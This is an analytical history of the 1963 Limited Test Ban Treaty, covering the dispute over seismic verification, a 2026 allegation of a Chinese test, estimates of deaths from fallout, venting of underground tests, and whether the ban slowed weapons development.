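Automatic stations seemed for a while to offer a way to settle the dispute over inspections. In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed seismic recorders, soon called "black boxes", in the nuclear countries. The Soviet government adopted the idea in December, but argued that the boxes would make inspections unnecessary, while the West thought they would only reduce the number needed. Moscow offered three boxes. On 1 April 1963 Washington and London proposed seven boxes and seven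 inspections a year, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's once-secret history of its own work (1968). In private Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. The Soviet Union stayed at two or three inspections until Khrushchev withdrew the offer at the Moscow talks in July.

A simple calculation shows how much difference it made whether there were seven inspections or three. Suppose that a country carries out five secret tests in a year, and that they are among 60 unidentified events from which the other side picks at random. The chance of visiting at least one test site is just under half with seven inspections and a little under a quarter with three. In practice, satellite photographs and other intelligence would guide the choice of sites, but inspectors might also visit the right place and find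 nothing. Neither number of inspections came close to guaranteeing that cheating would be exposed. The choice between them depended on how much risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating, which seismologists could not calculate.

### Whether verification was the real obstacle

The official American explanation is that scientists could not tell whether a significant number of underground events were tests or earthquakes, that inspections were therefore necessary, and that the Soviet Union would not allow enough of them. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. The United States offered to give up atmospheric tests without any inspections, so it demanded them only where detection was difficult. It also lowered the number it demanded when the science improved. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, and a treaty needed a two-thirds majority, so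 even an official who thought three inspections were plenty had to consider asking for seven. McNamara told colleagues in private, where he had no reason to pretend that he wanted an agreement, that the country ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one.

Critics of this explanation answer that many who demanded better verification did not want a ban at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in April 1963 that the United States could achieve or keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". No inspection system would have met that objection. Teller argued that secret underground tests made a comprehensive ban unworkable, but he wanted testing to continue in any case.

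Events after 1963 support the critics. In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated in a paper that, because detection had improved, three inspections a year would provide the same capability as seven had two years earlier. Khrushchev's earlier figure of three therefore met the American standard of 1963. The Joint Chiefs still objected. They argued that the Soviet Union could get significant results from tests too small to detect, and that a few inspections would hardly help, because a test that remained "undetected and unknown" would give nobody a reason to request one. This is a fair point about very small explosions, but it is also an argument against any inspection quota, including the seven the United States had proposed. The Chiefs said they would accept a ban with adequate control, but it is hard to see what control they would have found adequate.

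Soviet secrecy was also an obstacle, although the inspections, as proposed, offered few opportunities for the spying that Khrushchev feared. Under the 1961 draft, an inspection would normally have covered 200 square kilometres and never more than 500, so seven inspections a year would have opened less than 0.02 per cent of Soviet territory. Most of the unidentified seismic events were around the remote Kamchatka Peninsula, and the West offered to limit inspections in regions with few earthquakes, which included most of European Russia.

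Khrushchev's fear of inspection had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers", and the U-2 flights had shown how much Washington wanted to see inside the country. But Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also kept inspectors out because "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was hiding how small his arsenal was at least as much as any tests. The Soviet claim that national instruments were sufficient for monitoring therefore looks convenient too, although for larger explosions it turned out to be closer to the truth than the American estimates of 1959.

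Neither view is enough by itself. Small explosions were hard to identify, and without that difficulty Kennedy could probably have put a comprehensive ban before the Senate. But it does not explain why the treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. A large explosion in solid rock is easy to distinguish from most earthquakes, and even a high limit on yield would have stopped the biggest tests with little or no inspection. The governments had discussed such a threshold in 1960, but they left it out in 1963 and did not agree on one until 1974. The wish to continue testing explains that omission better than seismology does. The Joint Chiefs later opposed a threshold because the Soviet Union could use the permitted small tests to catch up in weapons development, a concern that better seismometers would not have resolved.

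### The allegation against China

The same argument returned in 2026 over a much smaller alleged explosion. A comprehensive treaty has existed since 1996 but is not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to conceal it (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for resuming American tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

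American officials then put the event at magnitude 2.75. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the evidence came from PS23, a seismic station in Kazakhstan. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake education group, places the station more than 450 miles (720 kilometres) from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. China's ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5.

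Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of TNT under the formula for hard rock. If China decoupled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tons. The formula is based on much larger explosions, so these figures show only the likely scale. The scale matters because the National Academies, as Liang reports, judged that tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield designs, whereas tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help to improve more advanced weapons.

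The seismic evidence does not settle whether there was a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the 1996 treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that its instruments had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were too far below that level for the CTBTO to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible.

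Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which compares signals with records of earlier events nearby. He knew the date of the alleged test but not the hour. He found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. None stood out as a nuclear test, though a computer had picked the events and analysts had not yet reviewed them.

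American intelligence may have other evidence that it has not published. A commentary from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) takes the lack of dissent from members of Congress as a sign that the assessment rests on good sources. But the institute thinks the dispute is hard to resolve objectively without on-site inspections, which the 1996 treaty provides for only once it is in force. Inspectors would have evidence to look for, even years later if the chamber survived. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that gamma rays from the debris could reveal the yield of a very small test with an average error of about 12 per cent, at least when measured within a year. Their results come from simulations, and the method would require China, or any other suspected country, to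 let foreigners bring a detector to within centimetres of the vessel that held the explosion.

Meanwhile, the United States is trying to get better at detecting tests from outside. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to study the signals of decoupled explosions (NNSA, 2026). Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, reported the experiment alongside China's earlier denial. The researchers used seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors and electromagnetic sensors. They also released radioactive tracers and sampled for them, since gas seeping through cracks in the rock may reveal a test too weak for seismometers to detect.

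## How much harm fallout did and what the ban changed

The 1963 treaty ended the American, Soviet and British tests that had spread most of the world's fallout. How many lives this saved depends on how much harm small doses of radiation do. Scientists argued about that throughout the 1950s and still cannot measure it directly. Estimates of deaths from fallout in the United States alone range from about 11,000 to 360,000.

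### The dispute over small doses

The AEC often compared fallout with the natural radiation people receive from rocks and space. In a 1955 pamphlet quoted in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers 2021), the agency said that radiation from the Nevada tests "does not constitute a serious hazard to any living thing outside the test site". In 1957 it added that the average American's exposure would be small compared with the natural dose. Teller likewise based his case for further testing on how little radiation each person received.

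This was correct as a statement about averages. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, calculates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that the world average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts. (The sievert measures dose adjusted for biological harm, and for gamma rays it is about the same as the gray.) People get about one millisievert every year just from natural sources outside the body.

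The average is a poor guide to the doses of people who lived near the tests. The tests gave the roughly 180,000 people in communities within 300 kilometres of the Nevada site an average of 2.8 millisieverts, and the most exposed received 60 to 90. Thyroid doses were higher still. Of 3,545 local people studied, five had received more than 3 grays to the thyroid, and all five had drunk milk from a family goat. The AEC had some warning of such problems. Burr and Montford report that its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food while the agency was publicly attacking its critics. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a private American group, writes that the AEC knew about the danger of contaminated milk for most of the years of testing in Nevada.

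Pauling could accept that each person's risk was tiny and still reach a very large number of deaths, because he multiplied the risk by the population of the world. This calculation rests on what radiation scientists call the linear no-threshold assumption: the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, and no dose is so small that it does no harm. As a formula:

extra deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

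Radiation protection specialists commonly use a round figure of a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. At the 1963 dose of 0.00011 sieverts, each person's added risk was 0.00011 × 0.05, or about 1 in 180,000. In a world population of about 3.2 billion, that one year's fallout would eventually kill about 17,600 people. The AEC could quote the individual risk and Pauling the total deaths, both with correct arithmetic.

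The estimated number of deaths from all atmospheric tests depends on how far into the future doses are counted. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites a 1993 UNSCEAR estimate of 30 million person-sieverts, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people, added up over all future time. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, that gives 1.5 million deaths, the same order of magnitude as the million that Pauling had predicted from the tests up to 1958. But much of this dose comes from carbon-14, which will expose people to very small doses for thousands of years. IARC suggests that it may be better to stop counting once the yearly dose becomes insignificant. That would reduce the total considerably, but the result would depend on what dose is judged insignificant.

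Nobody has shown that the assumption holds at such low doses. The US government study of fallout based its risk estimates mainly on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to its chapter *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population*. Many of them received far more radiation in an instant than fallout gave most people in decades. A few thousand extra cancers a year would be too few to detect among the millions that occur anyway. If the body repairs the damage from small doses, the calculation overestimates deaths, and if small doses do more harm per unit than large ones, it underestimates them. Pauling's prediction of serious birth defects in 200,000 children has less support. According to the American Scientist article, decades of studies of bomb survivors and medical patients have found no inherited effects of radiation, although such studies could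 miss a small effect.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits UNSCEAR's first report with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. The UNSCEAR report may have helped make fallout a respectable concern, but the negotiators in Moscow spent much more time on China and the withdrawal clause than on radiation doses.

### American estimates from doses

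In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute published estimates of iodine-131 fallout from the Nevada tests for every county in the contiguous United States. Its researchers started with records from a national network of monitoring stations that had collected fallout on sticky film. They used weather data to fill the gaps between stations, then estimated how much iodine passed from pasture to cows, to milk and to people of different ages.

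The doses varied widely with place and diet. A girl born in 1951 in St. George, Utah, downwind of the site, would have received about 0.3 grays to the thyroid if she drank ordinary cow's milk, 2 grays if she drank goat's milk, and 0.04 if she drank no milk. A girl of the same age in Los Angeles who drank cow's milk would have received 0.003. American children received 0.06 to 0.14 grays on average, according to IEER.

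From these doses, researchers at the institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, nearly all of them in people who were under 20 at some time between 1951 and 1957. About 400,000 thyroid cancers would have occurred in the same population anyway. The estimate has a wide 95 per cent range, from 11,300 to 212,000, partly because scientists long disagreed about whether iodine-131, which irradiates the thyroid slowly and unevenly, is as harmful as the same dose of X-rays. Thyroid cancers in children exposed to fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident suggest that iodine-131 is at least two-thirds as harmful.

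The figure of 11,000 deaths comes from a later study of Nevada and global fallout by the same institute and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The American Scientist article, by three scientists from the institute, derives it from gamma radiation outside the body, which would cause about 22,000 cancers of all kinds, half of them fatal. About 60 million people in the same population would develop cancer without any fallout. The figure is often misdescribed, including by the National Academies (2003), whose review of the draft study attributes most of the deaths to thyroid cancer caused by iodine-131. Fewer than a tenth of thyroid cancers are fatal, so even 49,000 cases would mean fewer than 4,900 deaths.

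On this reading, the figure of 11,000 excludes deaths from radioactive material that people ate, drank or breathed in. IEER adds about 2,500 from thyroid cancer, 550 from leukaemia and 3,000 from other cancers, for a total of roughly 17,000. The dose estimates are probably more reliable than the risk estimates. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* compares calculated doses with measurements of American milk from 1960 to early 1963 and reports good agreement for strontium-90 and iodine-131. The deaths cannot be checked in this way, because a cancer caused by fallout cannot be distinguished from any other. By 2006 only about half of the predicted cancers had appeared.

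### Higher estimates from death records

Meyers combined the institute's fallout estimates with death records from 2,949 counties, which avoided the problem of extrapolating from Hiroshima. In one model, he compared death rates before and after a county first received more than a set amount of iodine-131, using counties that had not yet passed that level as a control. Deaths rose by 0.293 a year per 1,000 residents, about 3 per cent of the usual rate. He calculated that this amounted to 359,600 extra deaths, 80,900 of them from cancer. A second model, based on average fallout over the preceding years, gave between 87,700 and 279,900 extra deaths, depending on which counties he included and whether he let the harm per unit of fallout vary with the amount.

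The comparison is reasonable because fallout depended partly on where rain happened to meet the cloud. Meyers also controlled for weather, income and other local conditions, and found no matching rise in deaths from road accidents. His study covers the whole country, while most earlier research on actual illness concentrated on Nevada, Utah and Arizona.

The pattern of deaths is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the known effects of radiation. Death rates in Meyers's first model rose for four or five years after the fallout arrived, then began to decline. In studies of exposed people, leukaemia and thyroid cancer appeared within a decade and most other tumours later. The rise in all deaths was also more than four times the rise in cancer deaths. Meyers cites evidence that radiation can cause heart disease and weaken the immune system, but these effects would have to be very large at such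 doses to explain the remaining deaths.

His checks also leave some doubt. In the second model, counties with more fallout had significantly fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia 6 to 20 years later, which fallout cannot plausibly explain. The effect disappears when he gives more populous counties more weight. He also has to assume that most people died in the county where they had been exposed, and he has no age-adjusted death rates from before 1959. The results are a good reason to look harder for effects that cancer models leave out, but they depend far too much on the choice of model to replace the lower estimates.

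### Radioactivity before and after the ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had finished their last atmospheric test series in 1962, so fallout was already changing when the treaty took effect in October 1963. The Baby Tooth Survey recorded exposure too slowly to show what happened next, but UNSCEAR gives yearly figures. The table shows world average doses in microsieverts (millionths of a sievert), which the committee calculated from models and fallout data. The last column shows strontium-90 on the ground in becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per square metre, and is based on measurements.

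| Year | Iodine-131 in food | Zirconium-95, from outside the body | Strontium-90 in food | Carbon-14 in food | Strontium-90 on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 337 |
| 1960 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 553 |
| 1962 | 20.4 | 19.0 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 728 |
| 1963 | 1.2 | 20.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 1,040 |
| 1964 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 1,340 |
| 1966 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 1,520 |

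The dose from iodine-131 fell by 94 per cent between 1962 and 1963 because the tests had already stopped and iodine-131 decays within weeks, not because of the treaty. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of about two months, so it lasted long enough to come down from the stratosphere through 1963 and then almost vanished.

Strontium-90, by contrast, kept building up on the ground after the treaty, because debris stayed in the atmosphere for a little over a year on average. The amount on the ground was nearly 50% higher in 1966 than in 1963. It then levelled off and slowly decayed to 825 becquerels per square metre in 1999. The dose from strontium in food began to fall earlier, after 1964, because much of that strontium came from fresh fallout landing on crops.

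Carbon-14 from bomb tests declined in the air because the oceans and living things absorbed it, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains almost none, diluted what was left. Radioactive decay played little part, since carbon-14 has a half-life of more than 5,000 years. The average dose from bomb carbon peaked at 7.7 microsieverts in 1964 and had dropped to about a quarter of that by 2000. It could drop only because nobody was adding much more carbon-14. The total dose from all fallout fell from 110 microsieverts in 1963 to less than 6 in the 1990s.

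The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 gives some idea of what would have happened without a treaty. The average dose from fallout outside the body fell from 22.4 microsieverts in 1958 to 4.8 in 1960 without a binding agreement, then rose to 38.1 by 1962 after testing resumed. A pause was therefore enough to produce a quick fall like the one after 1963, but the treaty kept the three largest sources of fallout from starting again.

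How much harm the treaty prevented depends on how much the United States and the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested in the atmosphere. American officials expected another Soviet test series in 1963 and were preparing their own for 1964. Nearly 30 per cent of the total external dose from fallout between 1945 and 1999 came in the years 1962 to 1965, mostly because of the 1961 and 1962 tests. Another round of tests on that scale would have added a similar amount. By the earlier calculation, each further year at the 1963 dose would have caused about 17,600 deaths worldwide.

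Meyers arrives at far larger benefits. The underground tests in Nevada after 1963 had about 34 times the total yield of the atmospheric tests he studied, so he multiplies his estimated deaths accordingly. This suggests that the treaty saved between 3 and 9.7 million American lives. As he acknowledges, testers probably used bigger bombs because the tests were underground, and public opposition might have ended open-air testing in Nevada anyway. The United States had also held its largest atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Open-air testing in Nevada on the scale he assumes was therefore never likely. But the more modest estimate still supports Burr and Montford's view that the treaty was a significant success for public health.

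### French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere

The table shows a small rise in iodine-131 in 1966, when France and China were the only countries testing in the atmosphere. China carried out 22 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. France held its first four in the Algerian desert and moved in 1966 to the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa in French Polynesia, where it tested in the atmosphere until 1974.

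According to UNSCEAR, Chinese tests were the main source of newly fallen strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere from 1968 to 1988. In the southern hemisphere, the main source was French tests until 1976 and Chinese tests after that. The total amount falling was much smaller by then. In 1970 people received about 7 microsieverts from fallout outside the body, compared with 37.5 in 1963. Over two-thirds of the 1970 dose came from caesium-137, most of which had been on the ground since the American, Soviet and British tests.

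People near the test sites had more reason to worry. The French hung most of their Pacific bombs from balloons, high enough to limit local fallout, and the wind usually carried the debris east over empty ocean. French scientists identified five tests whose debris reached inhabited islands. In July 1974, rain brought fallout down on Tahiti, 1,200 kilometres from the test site. The most exposed people received an estimated 1 to 5 millisieverts in the year after one of these tests.

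The evidence for China is poor. Early estimates of the external dose in towns in Gansu province, 400 to 800 kilometres from the test site, ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 millisieverts. Researchers who sampled soil in the north-west of the province between 1987 and 1992 estimated a dose of 1.5 to 10 millisieverts from caesium-137. The later estimates include doses that people would receive over many years afterwards, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but this difference may not explain so large a gap.

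### Venting and the private handling of violations

Underground tests released far less radioactivity than tests in the open air, though nobody has a complete account of what they released. UNSCEAR cites a count of 32 underground tests in Nevada that contaminated land outside the test site. The committee asked for a fuller list of the tests that vented and estimates of their releases, which it needed to improve its dose estimates.

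The best-known case is Baneberry, an American test of 18 December 1970. The bomb was hundreds of feet down, but the explosion opened a 315-foot (96-metre) crack in the ground nearby, and a cloud of radioactive dust rose to 8,000 feet (2,400 metres). The site's managers evacuated hundreds of workers, 86 of whom had been exposed to radiation and needed decontamination. Canadian authorities then detected particles from the test in Canada, which was a violation under a literal reading of the treaty's rule on debris.

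Soviet tests also vented across borders, and American officials privately described some of these incidents as "technical violations". A State Department paper in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), refers to a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". The two governments kept their disagreements secret so that venting would not become a political issue or turn the public against nuclear testing in general. This mattered more to American officials than to Soviet ones, understandably, since the Americans had to answer to voters and a free press. The secrecy probably helped preserve the treaty, because a public accusation from either side would have invited one in return. It also prevented people in the path of the fallout from learning how often their governments thought the treaty had been broken.

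The State Department also worried about another possible American violation. The Pentagon ran a secret programme called NICE DOG to monitor France's atmospheric tests in the Pacific. It did so to follow French progress and to collect data on the effects of nuclear explosions that the United States could no longer get from atmospheric tests of its own. In 1972 State Department officials objected that the programme amounted to taking part in atmospheric tests, which the treaty forbids. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, overruled them and let the monitoring go ahead.

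## Whether the treaty slowed the development of weapons

The Pentagon watched the French tests because the treaty had cut off its own data on atmospheric explosions. The treaty's critics say weapon designers lost little else. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for twelve years, subtitled her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament* "How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race". A later article in The New York Review of Books says she accused the superpowers of using arms control as a banner for subterfuge and half-truths. Burr and Montford praise the treaty for ending most fallout, but they also write that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

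The opposing view is that the treaty slowed weapons development, because underground tests cost more and cannot show everything that an open-air test can. McNamara made part of this argument to the Senate in August 1963. According to a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, he said that underground testing was harder and more expensive, and that the United States had more experience with it, so the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority. Slowing Soviet progress is compatible with the American programme continuing at full speed.

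### Test counts before and after 1963

The American counts below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). Pifer gives a total of 715 Soviet tests. UNSCEAR places 219 of them above ground or under water, which leaves 496 underground, all but two after the treaty. The rounded yields also come from UNSCEAR. The yields in the earlier rows cover tests above ground and under water, and those in the later rows cover all underground tests, including the few from before 1964. The table omits 1963, when the United States carried out 43 underground tests and the Soviet Union none.

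| Country and years | Above ground or under water | Underground | Tests per year | Yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–62 | 211 | 89 | 17 | 154 |
| United States, 1964–92 | 0 | 683 | 24 | 46 |
| Soviet Union, 1949–62 | 219 | 2 | 16 | 247 |
| Soviet Union, 1964–90 | 0 | 494 | 18 | 38 |
| Britain, 1952–62 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Britain, 1964–91 | 0 | 22 | 0.8 | a few at most |

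The 1970 essay claims that the arms race "merely moved underground" and that the total volume of testing grew. Measured by the number of tests, this is right for both superpowers, and averages over the whole period after the treaty understate the increase in the first years. The United States conducted about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958, 45 a year from 1964 to 1970, and 17 a year from 1971 until it stopped in 1992. Britain, which used the American site in Nevada for all its underground tests, tested less often after the treaty.

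Measured by yield, testing shrank when it moved underground. All the underground tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together released about a fifth of the energy of their earlier tests. The average American test above ground or under water yielded about 730 kilotons, and the average underground test 56 kilotons. But total yield is a poor measure of progress in weapon design. A few enormous bombs account for most of the earlier megatons, and a designer working on a small weapon can learn as much from a small explosion as from a large one.

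The counts also bear on Burr and Montford's point about routine, because the United States had begun year-round testing in Nevada in September 1961, almost two years before the treaty, and had carried out 89 underground tests by the end of 1962. The treaty did not start this routine, but it left no alternative to it. The Soviet Union had much less experience of underground testing when it signed, so the treaty plausibly did change how its weapons programme worked. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the agreement partly to both sides' confidence that their programmes could continue underground.

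### How a shaft or tunnel test works

Most underground tests took place at the bottom of a vertical shaft and were used to develop new weapons. At first, the main difficulty was drilling the shaft. According to a U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet, drilling a hole 36 inches (90 centimetres) wide and 1,000 feet (300 metres) deep could take up to 60 days, and the test packages needed much wider holes. Contractors at the test site worked with the drilling industry on new equipment, and by the late 1980s crews could drill a hole eight feet wide in six to eight weeks.

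The crew puts the bomb at the lower end of a canister up to 200 feet (60 metres) long, which also holds the measuring instruments. A tower over the shaft lowers the canister, which trails miles of cable. The crew then fills the hole with sand and gravel and seals it with plugs of coal-tar epoxy. When the bomb explodes, the instruments have a tiny fraction of a second to send their readings up the cables before the explosion destroys them.

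When Pifer visited the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 1988, his hosts showed him a shaft about three feet wide. American shafts were typically eight to ten feet wide, which left room for more instruments. He infers that each American test probably produced more information. If so, counting tests would be a misleading way to compare what the two countries learned.

Engineers use tunnel tests mainly to find out what a nuclear explosion does to other equipment. Miners may have to remove a million cubic feet (28,000 cubic metres) of rock, working three shifts a day. A long pipe runs from the bomb to chambers that hold missile nose cones, warheads, satellites or communications gear. The first burst of radiation travels down the pipe and strikes this equipment. Mechanical closures then block the pipe before the hot gas and debris can follow. In other experiments, miners dig out a large half-sphere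 and engineers explode a bomb on its floor to measure how much energy a surface explosion would send into the ground. Planners use the results to judge whether a weapon could destroy a missile silo or a buried command post.

An underground test can measure a bomb's yield, how its parts perform and what its radiation does to a target. It cannot reproduce a fireball in the open air, a wave at sea or the way a high-altitude explosion disrupts radio and radar over hundreds of kilometres. It also cannot show whether a complete weapon works from launch to explosion, because the bomb is tested without its missile.

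The extra cost of testing underground did not deter the United States in the 1960s. In the budget year after the treaty, the AEC planned to spend about a sixth of its weapons programme's operating budget on underground tests. By the late 1980s, testing at the Nevada site cost about $800 million a year for a little over twelve tests, or roughly $60 million each, which may well have limited their number. But the American rate fell only after 1970, so it is hard to attribute the fall to a treaty signed seven years earlier.

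### Weapons developed underground

The main new American weapon of the period was the missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The silo-launched Minuteman III carried the W62 warhead, and the submarine-launched Poseidon carried the W68. Warheads that share a missile have to be light, and both of these had yields far below a megaton, which made them well suited to testing in underground shafts.

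Warheads also had to survive a defence that used nuclear explosions against them, so the Pentagon tested nose cones in tunnels. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) quotes Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, as saying in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, Poseidon and Minuteman III would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. He added that an effective missile defence would most likely have been impossible without them. Walske was defending his own programme, so he had reason to overstate its achievements. But he named particular weapons and what the tests had contributed to them, and critics of the treaty point to the same weapons.

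The defensive missile, Spartan, needed a much bigger warhead, the W71, because it was meant to destroy its targets above the atmosphere. Nevada was unsuitable for a test of that size because predictions of ground motion suggested that it would damage buildings and lead to more claims than the government was willing to pay. The AEC instead chose Amchitka, an island off Alaska. In October 1969 it exploded a bomb of about one megaton there, in a test called Milrow, to check that the island could contain a larger explosion. It tested the Spartan warhead on 6 November 1971 in Cannikin, which has an official yield of "less than five megatons" and was by far the most powerful underground test the United States ever held.

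Cannikin is good evidence that the treaty did not confine weapon designers to small bombs, but it does not show that the treaty helped them. If atmospheric tests had stayed legal, the laboratories could have tested the same warheads in the atmosphere, and probably sooner. At most, these weapons show that the ban failed to stop their development.

### What the ban blocked or hampered

McNamara told the Senate that a country that broke the treaty could develop bombs in the range of many megatons, or study effects that underground tests show poorly or not at all. Countries that kept the treaty gave up these opportunities. However, he did not think the treaty tightly limited the size of bombs, because in his view lower-yield underground tests were enough to check designs of up to ten megatons or more.

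Testing the largest bombs underground at full yield was impractical. By the American cube-root rule for depth, a five-megaton explosion needs a hole about 6,800 feet (2.1 kilometres) deep. Bravo, at 15 megatons, would have needed about 3 kilometres, and the 50-megaton Soviet bomb of 1961 about 4.5 kilometres. These depths are rough estimates because the rule comes from much smaller tests. The explosions would also have shaken the ground very violently over a wide area.

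High-altitude tests had no substitute. In 1958 the United States exploded three small bombs some 300 miles (480 kilometres) above the South Atlantic to see how they affected communications and missiles, and in 1962 it held another high-altitude series over the Pacific. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a secret paper of 12 August 1963, noted that the Soviet Union might know things about radar blackout that the United States did not. The Chiefs expected that both countries could still build missile defences, but less satisfactory ones than further atmospheric tests would have allowed. They also regretted losing the chance to run realistic tests of weapons already in service.

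The ban also obstructed peaceful explosions. American engineers hoped to dig a second canal through Panama with about 250 explosions totalling 120 megatons. They would have had to evacuate 16,000 square kilometres for months, and some debris would almost certainly have crossed a border. Kennedy promised the Senate that he would seek permission from the other parties if such projects became practical. A 1968 cratering test in Nevada released radioactivity beyond the site. The government approved no more such tests, and the programme ended in the 1970s. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes its end mainly to the scale of the work and public dislike of any radioactivity, so the treaty was at most one of several obstacles.

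By the Chiefs' own account, the treaty blocked the development of weapons that had interested them little, while work on the weapons they cared about most could continue. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the United States would never catch up under the treaty, but they also wrote that they had not previously considered weapons of that size important. The United States probably led in small battlefield weapons, and the Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to catch up in time by testing underground, though at heavy expense.

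### The Joint Chiefs' conditions and what they cost

The Chiefs set four conditions for accepting a ban that exempted underground tests:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in an important field that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw quickly and simply.
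- If the treaty fell short on Soviet leads or on cheating, it must bring advantages elsewhere that made up for this.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were satisfied with the treaty's withdrawal terms and thought the Soviet Union could make only minor progress by cheating. They were less comfortable with the Soviet lead in large bombs, but accepted it because the treaty might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They worried most about "euphoria" in the West, by which they meant that voters and allies would stop paying for defence.

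To guard against this they asked for four safeguards, and these had more effect on later testing than the conditions did. In September Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders his "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on all of them, which helped bring round Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. The money followed within weeks. On 31 October 1963 the AEC explained its revised plans at a closed hearing, which Congress published with the secret parts removed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). The safeguards and the sums were these:

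- **Underground testing:** an aggressive and continuous programme. The AEC raised its spending for the year from $88.0 million to $130.6 million.
- **Laboratories:** modern buildings and research that would keep good scientists in weapons work. The AEC asked for twelve construction projects costing $17.9 million.
- **Readiness to test in the atmosphere again:** ships, aircraft, islands and instruments on standby. Spending rose from $6.0 million to $73.2 million.
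- **Detection:** better means of catching violations and following Soviet and Chinese progress. This was mainly the Pentagon's task and lay outside the AEC's request.

The AEC's testing budget more than doubled, from $94.0 million to $203.8 million, in the year the treaty took effect. More than 60 per cent of the increase went on preparing for the kind of test the treaty had just banned. Crews dredged the harbour at Johnston Island in the Pacific and equipped aircraft to take measurements. These preparations were meant to allow a weapon from the stockpile to be exploded in the atmosphere within two months of an order, compared with the almost eight months that Kennedy's government had needed in 1961 and 1962.

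Some of the building projects were only loosely connected to the treaty. They included an extension to the cafeteria at the Livermore laboratory and a health and safety building at Los Alamos that the budget office had earlier refused. Asked what had changed, General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's weapons division, said the government had consciously decided to show laboratory staff "that weapons work is still important to this country". Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, suggested that the purpose was partly psychological, and Betts agreed. Hosmer thought the safeguards would cost about a billion dollars for buildings and equipment, plus a quarter of a billion a year to run.

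The hearing is probably the best evidence for the view that the treaty helped the arms race. The promises made to secure the treaty gave the laboratories a new claim on public money and an official standard to hold the government to. In August 1963 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, had told the Senate that the underground programme would cover as many of the aims of unrestricted testing as feasible.

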